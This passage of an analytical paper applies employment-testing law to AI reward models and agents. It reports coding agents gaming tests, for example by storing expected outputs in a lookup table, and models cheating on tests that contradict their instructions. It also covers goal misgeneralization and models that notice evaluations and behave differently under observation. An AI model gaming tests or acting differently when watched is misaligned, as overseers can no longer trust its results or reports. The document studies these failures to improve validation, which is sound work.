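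Researchers have tried several causal remedies. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains reward models to make scores independent of length, a condition that counterfactual invariance implies. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses a related method and reports that average scores for maths answers barely changed with length, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Equal scores at every length are right only if fuller answers are no better. Fein and colleagues instead want length to make no difference among equally correct answers. The first aim corresponds to demographic parity and the second to equalized odds.

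*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method for training reward models that doesn't require anyone to name length as a problem. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, and rewrites answers to make one of those qualities better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also learns to score two answers as a tie when they are attached to an unrelated question, because neither helps with that question. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

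| Training method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

The gains are large for safety and reasoning. On hard chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM in some other versions of the experiment, for example by about 3 points with Qwen2.5-7B. RewardBench measures only whether a reward model picks the better answer, not what happens when a language model trains on its scores.

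Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show why that difference matters. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, against a reward model and subtracted points for length. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The penalty probably also made the model hedge less, since reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores.

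They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another feature, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on the answers the language model writes after training, which the fixed set may not resemble. An employer has a similar problem if it validates a test on its current staff and then gives it to applicants who have studied for it.

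### The coin at the end of the level

The coin-collecting agent shows how the legal test handles a case where the target is correct but the agent learns the wrong rule. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found that the agent kept running to the end of the level after they moved the coin. It still avoided obstacles competently, so it had kept its skills and failed only to pursue the intended goal.

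The agent still picked up many coins on the way. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. Most of those successes could therefore have been accidental, and a developer who looked only at the success rate might have thought the agent was pursuing the coin fairly well.

In the legal test's terms, the job is to reach the coin and the criterion is being at the end of the level. This criterion would have passed a criterion-related study on the training levels, because it predicted the coin's location perfectly there. Content validation would have done better, because it involves checking whether the training levels are a fair sample of the levels the agent will face.

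The search for an alternative also works well here, because a small change to the training levels can provide one. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour on the new ones. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that could find coins anywhere by spreading them over the last fifth of each level. A small change isn't always enough. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

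Another of their games involved keys and chests, with a reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to collect every one. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Collecting every key was a job-related criterion in training but not in the test. A validation study done in the training setting would not detect that change.

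### Code that passes its tests

A *coding agent* is a language model that writes, runs and revises programs with little supervision. Agents now write more code than people can read, so developers often rely on automated tests to judge it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests. The visible tests checked one function at a time, while hidden tests checked whether the same functions worked together, which the specification also required. The table shows three of the resulting programs.

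| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| "Compiler" that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| Database with functions that don't work together | 100% | 35% |

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. For the first entry, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and printed the stored result. The agent had written the genuine compiler earlier, but the software managing the run kept the version that did best on the visible tests, which was the lookup table.

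This is mainly a fault in the target, like the supervisors' rankings at the paper mill. The construct was working software, and the visible tests left out part of it. Adding tests of how functions work together reduced the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 points to 9 for the database task. But it increased the gap by 25 points for the compiler task, perhaps because the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands in closely connected code.

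Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. That seems too broad, because an agent that tries to build a working database and fails also produces a gap. They found that deliberate exploits were rare and weaker models had larger gaps, which fits a lack of skill at least as well as it fits gaming the measure.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this ambiguity by changing tests to contradict the written instructions. No program could follow the instructions and pass, so every pass was a violation. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) passed 76 percent of one set of realistic software tasks but only 2.9 percent of a set of shorter problems. So agents of that generation sometimes gamed tests, and how often depended heavily on the task.

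Hidden tests are not always the best way to catch this. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language model reading the code was very good at spotting clear cases, and that hidden tests added little. Their agents had easy ways to cheat that are visible in the code, such as writing the expected answers into the program. The database's fault is harder to see because each part looks reasonable by itself.

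### What carries over

Job analysis carries over best, because many of these failures began with a loose statement of the task. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 a set of short problems whose tests contradicted themselves, and told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests. It cheated on 92 percent of the problems. When they told it to stop and report any faulty test, the rate fell to 1 percent. OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time under the same instruction, so a clear job description helps but doesn't guarantee compliance.

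A developer should do this analysis before training, while the target is still easy to change. For hiring tests, the Code of Federal Regulations (2000) accepts any method of job analysis that supplies the information a validation study needs, so the requirement can be adapted. AI developers often skip this analysis even for their own tests. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the AI benchmarks in one review had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and nearly half gave no evidence or argument that they measured it.

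The preference for direct measurement carries over too. A developer who wants informative answers can check their facts instead of counting words, and one who wants a working database can run the kinds of queries customers will run. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the psychologists' three kinds of validity to AI agents. Content validity depends on whether a test covers the full task or only the part that is easy to measure, and the visible tests in SpecBench covered only the easy part.

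The burden of proof should also fall on the developer or deployer, as it does on employers, because they hold the evidence. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting reward models, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Twelve did show that answers improved after training, but not whether other unwanted features had changed. If users had to prove that a correction failed, this missing evidence would help the developer, whereas it would count against a developer who had to justify the correction.

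That evidence is feasible to gather. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different language models, or to pick the best of many answers, and then checking the output for length, confidence and flattery as well as quality.

### What starts an inquiry without a protected group

A reward model's preference for long answers may not disadvantage any protected group, so it would lack what usually triggers the legal test. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) points out that existing discrimination law doesn't apply to many uses of generative AI because they don't allocate jobs, homes or loans. Without some other trigger, a developer would have to justify either none of a model's features or all of them, and nobody can list every feature of a large model.

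Sometimes a protected group is involved after all. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models are biased against African American Language. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) finds a dialect preference in most reward models it tested, but the favoured dialect changed with the topic. Averaging over topics could therefore hide the problem, so a check for it would need to compare groups within each kind of task.

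The best general reply is to use other triggers, such as failure when conditions change. Suppose developers borrowed the four-fifths figure and investigated any program whose score on hidden tests was less than 0.8 of its score on visible tests. The lookup table would have a ratio of 0 and the database 0.35, so both would need explaining. The genuine compiler, at 0.81, would narrowly avoid investigation even though it failed most of the hidden tests. That is reasonable for a test of shortcuts, because it is more important to improve a weak program that takes no shortcuts than to explain its scores.

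Harm to users is another trigger, and it would apply to the length penalty, which gave people shorter, more confident answers that were more often wrong. Both triggers depend on somebody measuring the right thing, so a shortcut that fails only in untested conditions would set off neither. A hiring disparity, by contrast, shows up in records that employers ordinarily keep. The 0.8 threshold is also arbitrary, as it was for hiring.

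### The developer sets the standard it must meet

A developer has more freedom than an employer to redescribe the job, because it may invent the task, write the target and choose the tests. If its reward model favours flattery, the developer can say that pleasing users was the job. The business necessity standard can be loose even for employers. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes that on one reading, any policy that raises profits and helps a firm avoid decline could qualify.

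Sometimes the developer hasn't decided what the task is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The agent had learned the wrong rule if the task was to collect lines, but the right one if the task was to collect yellow things. The training reward didn't distinguish between the two tasks, and a developer who defined the task after the test could choose the definition that suited the result.

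The reply is to settle the description early and let other people write the tests. SpecBench comes close to this. Its specification states that functions will have to work together, the tests are hidden from the agent, and a reference program passes all of them, so nobody can complain that they require something impossible or new. Crome doesn't provide the same protection, because a language model decides which qualities of an answer count, without input from the people who will read the answers.

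This reply works less well when users disagree about what they want. A customer can show that a database doesn't return the right records, but there may be no specification that settles how agreeable a chatbot should be. If the developer published a description of the task, users could still hold the developer to it.

### A model with many jobs

Under Title VII, the test is whether a criterion is related to "the position in question", but a general-purpose model has no single position. Length can be a legitimate feature when the model answers a medical question for a patient who needs detail, but a nuisance when it gives someone the time of a train.

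A developer also can't easily avoid the problem by validating general ability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes growing interest in testing general abilities and disagreement about what the results mean. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examines scores on twelve benchmarks, some meant to measure economically useful work. It uses two standard methods to test whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct, and the results conflict. One method tests for a separate ability behind those benchmarks, and the other tests what their scores predict.

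A better reply is to validate the model for each use, and to place much of the burden on the company that deploys it. A hospital or a railway knows what its users need, even if the model's developer doesn't. The Guidelines likewise require each employer that buys a test from a publisher to show that the test suits the job, even when many employers buy the same one.

But the uses share one reward model, and a correction that works on average can fail in each of them. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that had cut the average correlation between length and score, with all questions pooled, from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same question, all four of the newer reward models now tended to score shorter ones higher, and in three the link between length and score was stronger than before the correction. Fein and colleagues built a new correction for open-ended questions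 instead of reusing the one they had made for maths. A developer can therefore validate each use separately, but every use adds work, and the developer will not foresee them all.

### Models that recognise a test

A capable model may behave differently if it detects a test, unlike a height requirement, which stays the same when an inspector arrives. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can distort results in either direction. A model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it has worked out that a simulated action will have no real consequences.

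Models are getting better at recognizing evaluations, but how often they mention this unprompted is a poor guide to how often they notice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. Yet the rate at which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests, and treats their rate only as a lower limit on how often models notice. It also reports that when Anthropic suppressed these signs of awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some test scenarios.

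This problem is more serious for agents than for reward models. A reward model can be tested on answers from real use, and a pair of ordinary answers contains little that would reveal an audit. Job applicants also behave differently at interviews than at work, and employers have long dealt with this by reviewing work samples and keeping new staff on probation.

Both methods have counterparts for agents. A developer can judge the finished work instead of the agent's conduct. If the work is a compiler, for example, the developer can test it on new programs. A lookup table would fail even if it recognised the test, and a reviewer can search the code for anything that makes it act differently under test. When conduct leaves no product to check, as when an agent handles a customer's private files, the developer can start with limited permissions and review records of real use before extending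 them. This probation will still miss an agent that misbehaves only in rare situations or only once it has more access, so a good test record is weak evidence about those cases.
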